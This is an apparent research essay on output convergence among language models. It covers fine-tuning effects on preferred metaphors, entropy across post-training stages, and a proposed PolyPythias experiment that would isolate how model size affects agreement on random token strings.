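| Stage | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.82 | 5.88 | 8.69 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.74 | 2.44 | 5.62 |
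| DPO | 3.36 | 2.18 | 5.75 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.26 | 2.15 | 5.92 |

The 7B and 32B OLMo models had almost the same score before fine-tuning, but differed by more than one bit afterward. The larger model may learn common answers more readily from fine-tuning, which would mean that the effect of size depends on post-training. But these are only two models, from different releases, so differences in their training recipes may explain the gap. The base models' scores are also inflated, because a base model often continues a prompt with something other than an answer.

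A second test avoided that problem by comparing the probabilities the base models gave to the most popular candidate answers. In 56% to 68% of categories, these models already ranked the other models' top answer first, compared with 17% by chance. For the 32B model, the share was 68% both before and after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mainly raised the probability of an answer the model already preferred.

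Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, reached a similar conclusion by intervening in the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, 30 of which showed how to write a metaphor but never used the topics in the test. This was enough to reveal strong preferences, such as comparing time to a river. They then added one example per topic:

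- If the example used the model's favourite comparison, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of new metaphors, depending on the topic.
- If it used the sixth most common one, the figure was 1% to 12%.
- If it used an implausible one, such as "time is a sandwich", the model did not pick it up. In a separate test on the topic of time, five to seven copies of the example were needed.

Fine-tuning can therefore introduce a new answer, but doing so takes more examples than strengthening an old one. This was a small experiment on one model, and commercial fine-tuning sets are far larger.

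Base models also repeated particular metaphors often. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors. OLMo 3 7B compared it to a thief in 85% of its metaphors, and Qwen3 8B did so in 76%. Although each model was very repetitive, Llama and OLMo could have produced the same comparison for time in at most 24% of cases. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but their most common comparisons for nostalgia and hope differed.

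Repetition within a model is a poor measure of agreement between models. Much of what Fortier and colleagues measured is repetition within a model. This includes their finding that each model's replies are already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, in models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their base models all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study provides no evidence of a size trend before post-training.

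The two studies make it unlikely that post-training creates all of the similarity between models. They don't show how much of the apparent effect of size comes from post-training, because *The One-Word Census* reports that size, release date and post-training vary together in its panel. Both studies also used ordinary, readable prompts, and a random string may not trigger the same preferences.

### An experiment that would isolate size

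No published experiment seems to have measured how agreement on random tokens changes with model size while keeping the training text, tokenizer and training method fixed. Most of what such an experiment needs already exists, since *PolyPythias* provides ten runs at each of the five sizes that Fehlauer and colleagues compared, with 154 checkpoints per run.

Researchers could give all 50 finished models the same inputs, for example 2,000 sequences of 64 tokens of each of these kinds:

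- ordinary text that the models have not seen
- the same text with a quarter, half or all of its words shuffled
- the same text with 10% of its characters replaced
- tokens drawn independently according to their frequency in the training text
- token ids drawn uniformly at random
- searched prompts, with an equal number found on each size

Comparing tokens drawn by frequency with tokens drawn uniformly would show whether unusual tokens affect agreement in addition to the lack of order. All sequences should end in the same token, so passages cut from real documents need to be ones that already end in it.

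The main measure could be JS divergence between two models' next-token predictions, along with top-1 agreement and the entropy of each prediction. Dividing by the mismatched-inputs baseline for the same kind of input separates a response to the string from a shared default:

matching gain = 1 − JS(same input) / JS(different inputs)

The gain is 0 if the two models' predictions are no more similar when they are given the same string than when they are given different ones, and 1 if their predictions for the same string are identical. It becomes unstable when predictions hardly vary between strings, so both divergences should be reported with it. For activations, nearest-neighbour overlap at a fixed relative depth would serve the same purpose, with shuffled inputs as the null. The step-0 checkpoints provide untrained networks for comparison.

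Researchers should compare pairs of models from every combination of sizes. Rawal and Toneva's results suggest that models might agree most with others of similar size, and comparing only copies of the same size would miss this pattern. Researchers should also report results with and without failed runs, and compute confidence intervals by resampling whole runs.

The results would distinguish several explanations:

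| As size grows, on random token ids | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Divergence falls and matching gain rises | Larger models respond more similarly to the particular string |
| Divergence falls but matching gain does not rise | Larger models share a default more closely |
| Neither changes, while agreement on ordinary text rises | Closer fit to the training text explains the trend there |
| Divergence rises | Larger models use the string in ways that differ more from run to run |

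Fully trained models of different sizes also differ in capability. To separate the effects of size and capability on agreement, researchers could compare small models at the end of training with larger ones at an earlier checkpoint, where their loss on ordinary text is the same. The larger models would have seen less text by then, so no single comparison can vary size while keeping both loss and the amount of training text fixed. But if size affected agreement both at equal loss and after equal training, neither lower loss nor more text could fully explain the effect.

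Fine-tuning every run on the same small set of instructions and repeating the measurements, with and without an instruction around the random string, would test how post-training affects agreement. Training more models of one size on different text, with the original tokenizer, would show how much of the agreement depends on shared data.

Five sizes are few, but if size had no effect, they would fall in increasing order only once in 120 times. A greater limitation is that even the largest model, with 410 million parameters, is tiny by current standards. Training five new models with 7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each would take about 6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is about 44,000 hours on one modern AI chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. *PolyPythias* mentions ten 7-billion-parameter runs, and new ones would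 be unnecessary if their developers released the checkpoints.
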